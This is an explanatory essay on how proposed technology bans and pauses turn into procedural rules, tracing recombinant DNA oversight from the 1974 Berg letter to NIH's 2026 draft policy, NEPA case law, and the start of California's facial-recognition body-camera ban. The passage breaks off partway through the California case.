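# How proposed bans and pauses on technologies become procedural rules

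## Bans, pauses and procedural rules, and the four cases

Governments, scientists and treaty bodies sometimes respond to a new technology by proposing to ban it, either permanently or until they understand its risks better. These proposals often become rules about who must give permission, what users must study beforehand or what they must publish. This has happened in four fields since the 1970s. One is recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists splice together from different organisms. Another is facial recognition, which is software that matches an image of a face against a database of known faces. The third is gene drives, which are genetic elements that scientists engineer to pass to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so that they spread through a wild population. The fourth is frontier AI models, which take the most computation to train, more than 10^26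 operations under the laws of California and New York.

### What the terms mean

A ban is a prohibition with no end date, whatever its scope. The preprint *An anatomy of digital technology bans* points out that measures called bans are rarely complete prohibitions, and this is true of bans in American cities. Ten of these cities had banned facial recognition by July 2020, according to Spivack and Garvie (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States*. San Francisco, one of the ten, had to amend its ban within months because the text also stopped city employees from unlocking their work phones with their faces.

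A moratorium, or pause, is a prohibition meant to last until a date or until someone meets a stated condition. Spivack and Garvie call a pause with a date "time-bound" and a pause with a condition "directive". Springfield, Massachusetts, adopted a time-bound moratorium on facial recognition in early 2020, to run until 2025. A Massachusetts bill of 2019 proposed a directive moratorium, which would bar government use of biometric surveillance until a statute expressly authorised it. That statute would have to name the permitted users and purposes, require audits and protect civil rights.

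The two kinds of pause have different effects when a legislature does nothing. A time-bound pause expires and use resumes, possibly without safeguards. A one-year pause proposed in Maryland in 2020 would have expired this way, with no further vote. A directive pause continues, and if the legislature never acts, it is in effect a ban. It can also require that all its conditions be met before it ends. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2020), which urged a national moratorium in Canada, argued that the government should keep the pause in place if facial recognition met the tests for accuracy and bias but not those for data protection.

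A procedural rule sets out what someone must do before or while using a technology, without forbidding its use. Dilution is a change in a text, during drafting or later, that reduces what the text forbids or the consequences of a breach. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* reports an example of later dilution in Virginia, which replaced a ban on local police use with guidelines that allow broad use. Calling a change a dilution does not imply that the stronger text was better policy. San Francisco's exemption for phone locks was a dilution, but few people would want the original wording back. When a procedural rule replaces a ban or pause, the rule left in force is the surviving rule.

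### A scale of strictness

Several forms of rule fall between a ban and no rule at all. The table below starts with "No police force may use live facial recognition" and lists progressively looser versions. Live facial recognition means matching the faces in a video feed against a watchlist as people pass, rather than searching a stored image afterwards.

| Form of rule | The sentence, rewritten | If nobody acts | Who decides | Who must prove what | Usual cost of a breach |
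|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No police force may use live facial recognition. | Police cannot use it. | The legislature, once, for everyone | Supporters of the technology must make the case for repeal. | A penalty or court order against the use itself |
| Moratorium | No police force may use live facial recognition before 1 January 2030. | Police may use it from that date. | The legislature, a second time | Opponents must win a new vote before the date. | As for a ban, until the date |
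| Conditional prohibition | No police force may use live facial recognition except to find a missing child or a murder suspect. | Police may use it when they think the exception applies. | The police force first, a court afterwards | Police must show, if someone sues, that the case fit the exception. | As for a ban, if the court disagrees with the police |
| Approval requirement | No police force may use live facial recognition unless a judge has authorised the deployment. | Police cannot use it. | The judge | Police must persuade the judge in advance. | A penalty for acting without permission, even where the judge would have agreed |
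| Duty to assess | Before using live facial recognition, a police force must assess in writing its error rates and its effect on privacy. | Police must wait until they have written the assessment, then may go ahead. | The police force | Police must show that they considered the effects, but not that the effects are acceptable. | A court may halt the use until the force repeats the work. |
| Disclosure duty | A police force that uses live facial recognition must publish the number of deployments and arrests each year. | Police may use it. | The police force | Critics must find the harm in the figures. | A fine or an order to publish, while the use continues |
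| Voluntary guidance | Police forces should follow the national code of practice on live facial recognition. | Police may use it. | The police force | Nobody has to prove anything. | Criticism |

The column on inaction separates rules with similar wording, and American drug law shows how much that difference can matter. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing with the Food and Drug Administration, provided the agency did not object. The Kefauver-Harris Amendment of that year required the agency to approve a drug before it could be sold, so a company could no longer go ahead if the agency did nothing. The amendment also changed the burden of proof by requiring manufacturers to show through controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe.

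A conditional prohibition and an approval requirement can contain identical exceptions, but they differ in who applies the exceptions first. Under a conditional prohibition, the user does, and a court reviews the decision later if somebody sues and has the evidence to do so. Under an approval requirement, an outsider applies them in advance. That outsider can be a judge, and ASIS International's *Facial Recognition in the United States* names Massachusetts and Washington as states where police need a warrant or court order. Approval can also be democratic. The Policing Project's *The Growing World of Face Recognition Legislation* has a category for laws that require democratic approval before police acquire or use surveillance technology.

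Statutes usually combine several forms. Washington's 2020 law, as Spivack and Garvie describe it, requires a warrant only for ongoing or near-real-time use. Other uses are subject to duties further down the scale, such as an accountability report before a new system goes into service and disclosure to criminal defendants. The labels "approval requirement" and "disclosure law" each describe only part of such a law.

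A narrow scope or the lack of an effective penalty can also weaken a text without changing its place on the scale. California's 2019 law prohibited facial recognition only with police body cameras, and only until 1 January 2023. Spivack and Garvie class it as a narrow regulatory law because it covered a single use, though for that use it was a moratorium. The scale also ranks rules by what they require on paper, but a ban that nobody can enforce in court may restrain police less than a reporting duty backed by a heavy fine.

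### A purely procedural duty: *Robertson v. Methow Valley*

The clearest statement of a purely procedural duty is in American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. The statement must cover the expected impact, any unavoidable harm and the alternatives. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that NEPA allows an agency to go ahead despite serious predicted harm, as long as the statement adequately assesses that harm.

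The case began in 1978, when a company applied to the Forest Service for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in an undeveloped part of Washington state. The Forest Service's study compared five levels of development, the largest with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. It found that building on private land in the valley below would damage air quality and the mule deer herd. Most of the remedies were up to the county and state, and the study described the proposed measures as conceptual. A federal appeals court found this inadequate. It held that the Act required agencies to act against the harm, and therefore to have a detailed plan before granting a permit.

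The Supreme Court reversed unanimously, reading NEPA as a statute that "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, said the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort while expecting to lose every mule deer in the herd, so long as it had properly studied that loss. He contrasted NEPA, which restricts how agencies decide, with the Endangered Species Act, which restricts outcomes by requiring agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a listed species.

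Stevens wrote that the procedures are "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", for two reasons. Officials have to consider the consequences before they commit money, and publication gives other people information they can act on. In this case the county received notice of the likely damage while it still had time to plan, and residents received a document they could challenge.

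Oliver Houck, a law professor at Tulane University, argues in *Arbitrary and Capricious* (2020) that the Court misread the statute. He cites the six environmental goals that Congress wrote into NEPA, and a hearing at which its lead sponsor, Senator Henry Jackson, agreed that declarations without a means of implementation would be nothing more than declarations. Houck also argues that the appeals court had demanded firm remedies only because the Forest Service relied on them to call the harm minor. That is a fair account of the appeals court's reasoning about the deer. But that court had also read the Act as requiring action against harm, in words that the Supreme Court quoted, so the justices were answering a question the case had raised. Their reading has been the law ever since.

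The resort was never built, as The Seattle Times' *No Peace In The Valley* (1999) recounts. New legal challenges to the Forest Service's studies delayed the project further, and its investors ran out of cash in late 1991. The next owner gave up downhill skiing and planned a smaller resort with a golf course, but withdrew that plan in December 1999, after the state's Department of Ecology tentatively denied it several key water rights. These two failures involved rules at different points on the scale. The first involved a duty to assess, which gave opponents time. Delay was expensive for investors who were already short of money, though nobody can say how much of the collapse it caused. The second involved an approval requirement, the water permit, and a tentative denial was enough to make the owner withdraw.

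The consequences of neglecting a duty to assess depend on how closely judges read the assessment. In 2023 an appeals court threw out federal approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah because the environmental statement, though more than 3,600 pages long, did not analyse in detail the extra oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* in May 2025. The majority called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and told lower courts to give agencies substantial deference (the opinion's introduction appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review*, 2025). Construction had still not begun when the Court ruled, more than three years after the original approval.

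Dobkin (2025) considers the case in light of the longer-running question of whether litigation has turned a disclosure law into a means of blocking projects. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) is sceptical that it has, noting that agencies win most NEPA suits and citing a survey that found only one in 450 NEPA decisions went to court between 2001 and 2013. Even a rare lawsuit, however, may ruin the project it targets. Columbia Law School also expects courts to keep enforcing the duty where an agency has missed something major. Still, the ruling reduced the consequences of a breach without changing the Act's text, so comparing drafts will not reveal this weakening.

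### The four cases

| Case | What was proposed, and when | What was adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974: a voluntary pause on certain experiments, called for by scientists | 1976: research guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health, with containment matched to risk |
| Facial recognition, California | 2019: a ban on use with police body cameras | 2019: a moratorium on that use, which lapsed in 2023 |
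| Facial recognition, Washington state | 2019: a moratorium on government use while a task force studied it | 2020: reports, testing, and warrants for real-time use |
| Facial recognition, European Union | 2023: a ban on live use in public places, in the European Parliament's text | 2024: police use for listed purposes, with prior authorisation |
| Gene drives | 2016: a moratorium, sought by campaign groups under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity | 2018: a call for precaution and case-by-case risk assessment |
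| Frontier AI | 2024 and 2025: a bar on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of severe harm, in California and New York bills | 2025 onwards: duties to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |

The cases differ in whether the stricter version ever took effect. Scientists observed the DNA pause until guidelines replaced it, which is roughly how a conditional pause should end. In most of the other cases, legislators or negotiators weakened the text before it took effect, so any estimate of what the stricter version would have achieved has no observed results to draw on. California's body-camera law is an intermediate case because police there were under a prohibition for three years, but its sponsor had first proposed a longer one.

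The frontier AI bills, as first written, also differ from the other cases. Each contained a deployment bar, a clause forbidding the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Neither would have paused the training of new models or barred all releases until a set date. A developer that judged the risk reasonable could have released its model and defended that judgment later if the state sued. A deployment bar is a conditional prohibition on the scale above, and replacing it with a disclosure duty is a smaller change than replacing a ban would have been.

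## Recombinant DNA: a pause ended by conditions that scientists wrote

Recombinant DNA is the only one of the four cases in which the people subject to a pause proposed it, followed it and wrote the terms for ending it. It is also the oldest case, so the rules that replaced the pause have a fifty-year record.

### The technique and the 1974 letter

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts an organism's DNA into fragments with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. The biologist then joins a fragment to a vector, a piece of DNA that a cell will copy. Most vectors are either viruses that infect bacteria or plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome. Once the joined molecule is inside a host cell, the cell's descendants carry copies of it. The usual host in the 1970s was K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.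 Other strains live in the human gut.

The first alarm was over an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. His student Janet Mertz was to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals, into *E. coli*. Microbiologists who heard of the plan in 1971 feared the bacteria could harm people if they escaped, and Berg called it off early in 1972 (Peterson, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, 2010). A year later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two Californian scientists, simplified the technique so much that it was "possible for anybody to do anything", as Berg put it (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*, 2025). Scientists at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to form a panel.

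The panel's reply, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), was published in July 1974 and became known as the Berg letter. It asked scientists throughout the world to join the signers in deferring two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signers asked only for careful thought about a third and much larger group, experiments that put fragments of animal DNA into bacteria. Peterson reports that the panel disagreed about pausing this group because its hazards varied so much. The pause was therefore narrower than newspaper headlines about a ban on genetic research suggested.

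The letter proposed a directive moratorium, as defined in the previous section, although nobody could enforce it. The signers wanted the deferral to last until scientists either had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate methods to stop the molecules spreading. Scientists could therefore end the pause without knowing how dangerous the molecules were, as long as they could contain them, and that is roughly what they did. The signers did not say who would judge whether scientists had met either condition. They proposed an international meeting for early 1975, and in practice the researchers who attended it, many of whom wanted to resume work, made the judgment.

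Scientists everywhere observed the letter although it had no legal force, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The Library attributes the later success of self-regulation to scientists' sense of professional obligation, their habit of taking guidance from committees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and their reliance on NIH to pay for most of the work. Britain's Medical Research Council also backed the pause, essentially banning the listed experiments in its own field a year after a smallpox infection from a London laboratory had killed two people. Peterson also describes a commercial supplier that sent restriction enzymes to Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, with a printed notice that buyers must not use them for the deferred experiments.

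### Asilomar, February 1975

The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Three working groups had prepared proposals, and they differed on whether to forbid anything. The group on plasmids sorted experiments into six classes and wanted to temporarily forbid the sixth. The group on animal viruses thought that the National Cancer Institute's existing safety rules for tumour viruses would be enough. One of its members, Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted more data before any recombinant work went ahead.

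Some participants did not want to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the pause would become a permanent ban. Others thought governments would impose a ban if scientists did not take the hazards seriously. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. The participants could then keep the pause for a few experiments and allow the rest under certain conditions. As a further safeguard, Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, proposed breeding bacteria and vectors that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last evening, the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. Distillations quotes Berg's recollection that they "put the fear of God into the audience".

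*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers whose strength matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers admitted that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and expected to reclassify them as evidence came in. Three kinds of experiment stayed on hold because no existing facility seemed safe enough: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

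The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Distillations treats this as the end of the pause, which would make it about seven months long. Peterson dates the resumption to NIH's final guidelines in June 1976, nearly two years after the letter. The dates probably differ partly because the riskier experiments required weakened bacteria that scientists were still breeding.

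### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) spent 1975 turning the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. Many scientists thought its first complete draft weakened the statement. Several members who favoured restrictive rules had missed the meeting that adopted it. Berg protested and 48 biologists signed a joint letter, although these researchers stood to gain from the laxer draft. *Science* reported the dispute under the headline "NIH Group Stirs Storm by Drafting Laxer Rules". In response, NIH set up a subcommittee with more cautious members, and the RAC tightened the draft in December 1975.

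NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing before he issued the rules, which many scientists resented. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that the text used "should" more often than "shall", and that NIH changed some of the verbs after the hearing. He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains the two kinds of barrier that they combined. Physical containment had four levels:

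- **P1** was ordinary good practice in microbiology.
- **P2** added precautions, such as avoiding aerosols, the fine droplets that can carry bacteria through the air.
- **P3** required safety cabinets and a laboratory with lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air would leak in rather than out.
- **P4** required an isolated facility of the kind that scientists use for the most dangerous pathogens, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out.

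Biological containment had three levels, all based on *E. coli* K-12. EK1 was the standard strain with vectors that do not easily move to other bacteria. EK2 added mutations that weakened the strain, for example by making it need unusual nutrients, so that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. Scientists could use an EK2 or EK3 system only after the NIH director certified it on the RAC's advice. By January 1977 the director had certified three EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

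The guidelines also listed experiments that scientists were not to do for the time being. The table below shows how each of the three texts treated the main kinds of experiment.

| Kind of experiment | Berg letter, 1974 | Asilomar statement, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving microbes new resistance to antibiotics | Defer | Allow with moderate- or high-risk containment | Prohibit where it could undermine the treatment of disease |
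| Cloning genes for toxins | Defer, if the bacteria do not already make toxins | Defer | Prohibit for highly potent toxins, such as botulinum |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to bacterial vectors | Defer | Allow with moderate-risk containment and weakened hosts | Allow at P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Putting random fragments of animal DNA into bacteria | Weigh carefully | Allow, with moderate-risk containment for warm-blooded animals | Allow, at levels that depend on the animal |
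| Growing more than 10 litres of a culture that makes a harmful product | No recommendation | Defer | Prohibit, unless the RAC makes an exception |
| Releasing modified organisms into the environment | No recommendation | No specific rule | Prohibit |

NIH's guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar scientists' recommendations on antibiotic resistance, animal viruses and the release of recombinant organisms. Most of the weakening came through amendments made after NIH adopted the guidelines.

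For permitted experiments, the guidelines made approval a condition of funding. An applicant for an NIH grant had to estimate the experiment's hazard and state how it would be contained. A committee at the applicant's institution certified the laboratory, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the applicant's judgment. NIH (1976) announced that the rules governed its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded. NIH could withhold grants, but it had no statutory power to regulate anyone.

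### Classifying one experiment

Suppose that in 1977 a scientist with an NIH grant wants to find a chicken gene by breaking up all the DNA from some chicken cells and putting the mixed fragments into *E. coli* K-12. Biologists call this a shotgun experiment, and Singer's summary gives its classification.

1. The scientist checks the prohibited list. Chicken DNA does not come from a dangerous pathogen or carry a known toxin gene, and nobody plans to release the bacteria, so the experiment may go ahead under containment.
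2. The source is a bird and the fragments are a mixture. For this combination the guidelines require P3 with EK2, meaning a low-pressure laboratory and one of the certified weakened strains.
3. The scientist can reduce this by purifying the wanted fragment to 99% before joining it to a vector and showing that it has no harmful genes. The requirement then drops one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.
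4. Suppose instead that the scientist does the shotgun experiment and isolates one clone, a population of bacteria that all carry the same fragment. With rigorous evidence that the clone has no harmful genes, further work on it needs only P2 with EK1.

The procedure applies strict rules to a mixture of unknown genes, but a scientist can qualify for looser ones by finding out what is in it.

If the DNA is human instead of chicken, step 2 requires P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Human and other primate DNA ranked highest because it might include viruses that infect people, or genes that would act in the human body. No EK3 system existed, so only P4 was left, and hardly any laboratory had it. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that two new P4 facilities were almost ready, one of them a sealed trailer behind barbed wire at NIH's headquarters. The rules allowed scientists to clone human genes by this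 method, but for most scientists the condition worked like a pause. The one easier route was to use DNA from primate embryos, which needed only P3 with EK2 because embryos were less likely to carry viruses.

### Why stronger law failed

The guidelines did not cover privately funded work, and a committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could apply to all research in the country. Fredrickson counted 12 bills in the Congress of 1977 and 1978, while Distillations counts 16. The bills ranged from a total moratorium pending a risk assessment to licences for researchers and laboratories, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for members of Congress. Representative Richard Ottinger wanted to punish breaches of the NIH guidelines with prison and fines of up to $50,000.

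The most important bill was S. 1217, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced for the Carter administration on 1 April 1977 and then rewrote. His version would have created an 11-member national commission, made up mostly of nonscientists, to license and regulate laboratories. It passed committee that July, but in October the majority leader, Robert Byrd, had it set aside. A House bill, H.R. 11192, passed committee in spring 1978, but neither bill reached the floor.

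Scientists lobbied hard against these bills. Berg told Congress that governing the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and drive young scientists out of the field. Supporters of legislation were also divided, because some wanted a federal law that would override stricter local rules and others would not accept one. In February 1978 Berg drafted a sequel to his 1974 letter, reporting more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment, but he never published it. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill.

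In January 1980, Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed one more bill, which would only have required people not covered by the NIH guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering work. In three years the proposals before Congress had gone from a moratorium to licensing to disclosure, and none had passed. The administration used existing law as a partial substitute. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products of recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines, which gave drug companies a commercial reason to comply.

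Opponents also went to court under the National Environmental Policy Act. NIH had issued the guidelines before finishing an environmental impact statement on them, because Fredrickson judged that waiting would leave the research with no federal rules. In May 1977 Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. In a second suit, *Mack v. Califano*, the plaintiff tried to block an NIH study of the risks. NIH had filed its final statement by the time the court ruled on that suit in March 1978, and the court refused an injunction because NIH had "taken a hard look" at the consequences. The court read the Act as requiring agencies to study consequences, as the Supreme Court did eleven years later in *Methow Valley*.

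States and cities had more success, although New York's governor, Hugh Carey, vetoed a bill the state legislature passed in 1977. A local control became law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contrary to the National Library of Medicine's account that no federal, state or local control became law.

Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, and the Cambridge city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing opponent of the university, talked of Frankenstein. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium, and Harvard and MIT agreed to stop work at the P3 level while a board of residents studied the question. The board included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. It visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony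 and held a debate between two Nobel laureates, David Baltimore, who supported the research, and George Wald, who opposed it.

In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and passed an ordinance that let the work resume. The pause had lasted about seven months instead of three. The ordinance added some containment requirements and health monitoring to the NIH rules, and Time judged it only slightly stricter than they were. But a Cambridge laboratory that broke the rules was now violating city law as well as the terms of its grant. Several other cities and states passed their own rules, most of which also added to the NIH guidelines.

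### What the guidelines changed in practice

The containment levels affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to clone the natural human gene, for which the guidelines required P4, the highest containment level. In September 1978 the group took its materials to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a government research site in England. The experiment failed because DNA from the group's earlier work on rat insulin had contaminated the samples.

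Genentech, a small Californian company, assembled its gene chemically from the known structure of insulin, and its bacteria produced the human hormone in August 1978. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* describes the Harvard group as hampered by heavier restrictions because it worked with cloned genes. A chapter in *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) instead attributes Genentech's success to goals that were more commercial than a university department's. The rules clearly determined where the Harvard group did its experiment, but it is harder to say whether they determined who succeeded first, since Genentech had its result before the Harvard group went to England. If the guidelines did decide the outcome, they did so earlier, by making natural human DNA much harder to use than a synthetic gene.

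Companies outside NIH's reach, such as Genentech and Eli Lilly, also voluntarily submitted their large-scale production plans for review, according to LeRoy Walters's foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir. Walters is an ethicist at Georgetown University who served three terms on the RAC. Fredrickson believed that this review prevented delays in moving products from the laboratory to the factory.

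In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and the other in Italy. An NIH committee found that he had broken both the guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years, sanctions that Walters calls rather harsh. The sanctions came too late to stop the treatment, but they allowed NIH to punish conduct abroad, where it had authority only over its own money. The US government also used its control over research money in 2014, when it paused funding for gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

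Walters puts the total delay to recombinant DNA research at two or three years at most, but he helped run the system and thought well of it, and there is no unregulated field for comparison. Other evidence is mixed. Scientists completed more than 250 studies by early 1978, and by 1980 NIH was funding over 1,000 projects. But Fredrickson himself wrote that the guidelines were practically frozen for 30 months while the science moved on, and that researchers particularly resented having to get NIH's approval before every change to a project in progress. He also thought the restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", since some of the forbidden work would have supplied the evidence for relaxing the rules.

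### The relaxations of 1978 to 1982

According to Fredrickson, the guidelines needed revision within six months. NIH had promised to review them at least once a year but had written no procedure for changing them. The RAC began work on a new version in January 1977, and NIH published it on 22 December 1978, after two public hearings, a new environmental assessment and a review by Califano's lawyers. The hearings and reviews answered the critics' demands for openness, but they also kept in place restrictions that most of the experts no longer believed in. Britain had less to undo because it had adopted a few minimum rules and let practice develop case by case, and its working party had prohibited no experiment outright.

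The 1978 version exempted many experiments, lowered the containment for others and set out a way to amend the text after 30 days' public notice. Califano also added 14 members to the RAC, six of them not biologists. Johnson lists the changes that followed:

- In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies. Many researchers no longer had to send NIH the details of their experiments and had only to notify their local committee.
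- In November 1980 NIH lowered containment requirements again and simplified the notices further.
- In July 1981 NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines.

For most experiments the rule had moved from approval, to a notice, to nothing at all within three years.

In April 1981 Baltimore and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed going further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had signed the Berg letter and helped to organise Asilomar. A working group of the RAC disagreed, but the full committee published a proposal, based on a compromise by Baltimore, that replaced the prohibitions with warnings. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, published a rival version that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required NIH or a local committee to review certain experiments in advance. In February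 1982 the RAC chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3, and NIH published it in April. Johnson, writing at the time, shows that the committee considered ending the mandatory rules and rejected the idea, although Distillations dates their end to 1981.

By then the surviving rule required little of ordinary researchers. The vote still mattered for the remaining higher-risk experiments because it preserved NIH's only penalty.

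### Whether the scientists asked the right question

Many critics objected from the start to the scope of the discussion. The scientists at Asilomar debated how to do the research safely but did not take up whether to do it at all, and Baltimore's opening remarks excluded biological weapons. The guest list helped keep the agenda narrow. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People, but he could not come. He suggested a younger member of the group, whom the organisers turned down because they wanted senior scientists.

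Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the participants, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", and said that society should make that decision. Two years later Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, said on television that the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". He worried about scientists changing people's genes, as did Mertz, who had thought from the beginning that her work in Berg's laboratory might be a step towards eugenics.

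Defenders of Asilomar reply that the hazards it dealt with did not appear. Peterson reports that workshops in 1977 and 1978 generally concluded that the feared super-pathogens would not materialise, and that research resumed without any incident of material escaping from a laboratory. Because these laboratories were following containment rules, their early record could not show whether the organisms were harmless or just well contained. The years after 1981 are better evidence, because by then NIH had exempted most of the work. Walters, writing in 2000, concluded that recombinant DNA research had turned out not to pose unique dangers. James Watson, who signed the Berg letter and soon regretted it, more harshly called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

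Signer's objection would stand even if no bacterium ever escaped, so the safety record does not settle it. But part of his question came back to the RAC. From the mid-1980s the committee, which included members from outside science, held public, case-by-case reviews of proposals to transfer genes into human patients. The first authorised experiment took place in 1990. By then the research that made gene therapy possible was long established, and the committee was deciding how to carry out the therapy.

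A wider group at the outset might even have written looser rules. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists had especially lacked advice from infection experts, who knew that K-12 was unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. The Cambridge board is the closest thing to a test of lay judgment. Its residents arrived at almost the same rules as NIH, but they started from the NIH guidelines, and the ordinance they recommended also covered laboratory safety.

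### What is left of the guidelines

The guidelines are still in force as a condition of NIH funding. Institutions that receive NIH money and work with recombinant or synthetic DNA must register a biosafety committee to review the research. The committee needs NIH's approval before it lowers the containment for a project, and the institution must report serious accidents and violations. Fredrickson had wanted responsibility to return to the institutions, but in 1976 the scientists had preferred that NIH's headquarters make the decisions, because they did not want their own colleagues second-guessing their experiments.

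In an April 2019 notice, NIH ended the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's review of individual gene-therapy proposals, saying that other bodies already oversaw such trials. It then replaced the committee with one that had a broader remit covering emerging technologies.

Institutions must now publish the minutes of local committee meetings held from 1 June 2025, and NIH will publish the members' names, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). In September 2025 NIH announced a wider overhaul (NIH, 2025), and in August 2026 it released a draft policy to replace the guidelines.

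The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules beyond genetically modified material to natural pathogens, toxins and prions (infectious misfolded proteins), but would no longer cover genetically modified plants. Each institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance, valid for up to four years, before it could do any research under the policy. The draft would also loosen some current rules (NIH, 2026). A single committee member could approve certain low-risk experiments, which the present guidelines do not permit, and local committees could lower the containment for moderate-risk organisms without asking NIH. In exchange, institutions would have to post every incident report online, including reports of minor incidents that they would not have to send to NIH. At present the public has to request such reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

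NIH took comments until 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. Its main sanction would again be the loss of funding. It would cover all biomedical research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. As in 1976, a company that takes no NIH money could ignore it unless another law or regulator required compliance.

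## California's body-camera ban: a shorter term and a narrower scope

California's legislators weakened a ban on facial recognition by shortening its term, without changing what it prohibited. Its sponsor had already limited it to cameras that police officers wear or carry. NIH, by contrast, loosened its guidelines by rewriting what they required of each experiment.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019), police "shall not install, activate, or use any biometric surveillance system" in connection with an officer's camera or the data it collects. A definition near the start of the bill determines which cameras the ban covers, and a sunset clause in the last line repeals the whole section on 1 January 2023 unless legislators renew it.

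### From permanent to seven years to three

Phil Ting, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced AB 1215 in the Assembly, the lower house, in February 2019. The bill originally dealt with how long police should keep body-camera recordings (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2019). In April Ting replaced this text with a permanent ban on facial recognition in officers' cameras, and the Assembly passed the bill on 9 May by 45 votes to 17.

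The ACLU of Northern California (2019), a branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, and about two dozen other groups wrote in support of the ban. They argued that the public had accepted body cameras as a check on the police, and that facial recognition would make them a way to surveil the public instead. Police groups objected that officers would lose a useful tool. The Riverside Sheriffs' Association wanted facial recognition for events such as the Coachella music festival and the Los Angeles Olympics.

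Ting shortened the ban twice in the Senate. An amendment on 27 August set the repeal for 1 January 2027, seven years after the ban would take effect, and another on 6 September moved it up to 1 January 2023. Ting told the news site CalMatters that several senators "had a concern with the length of time".

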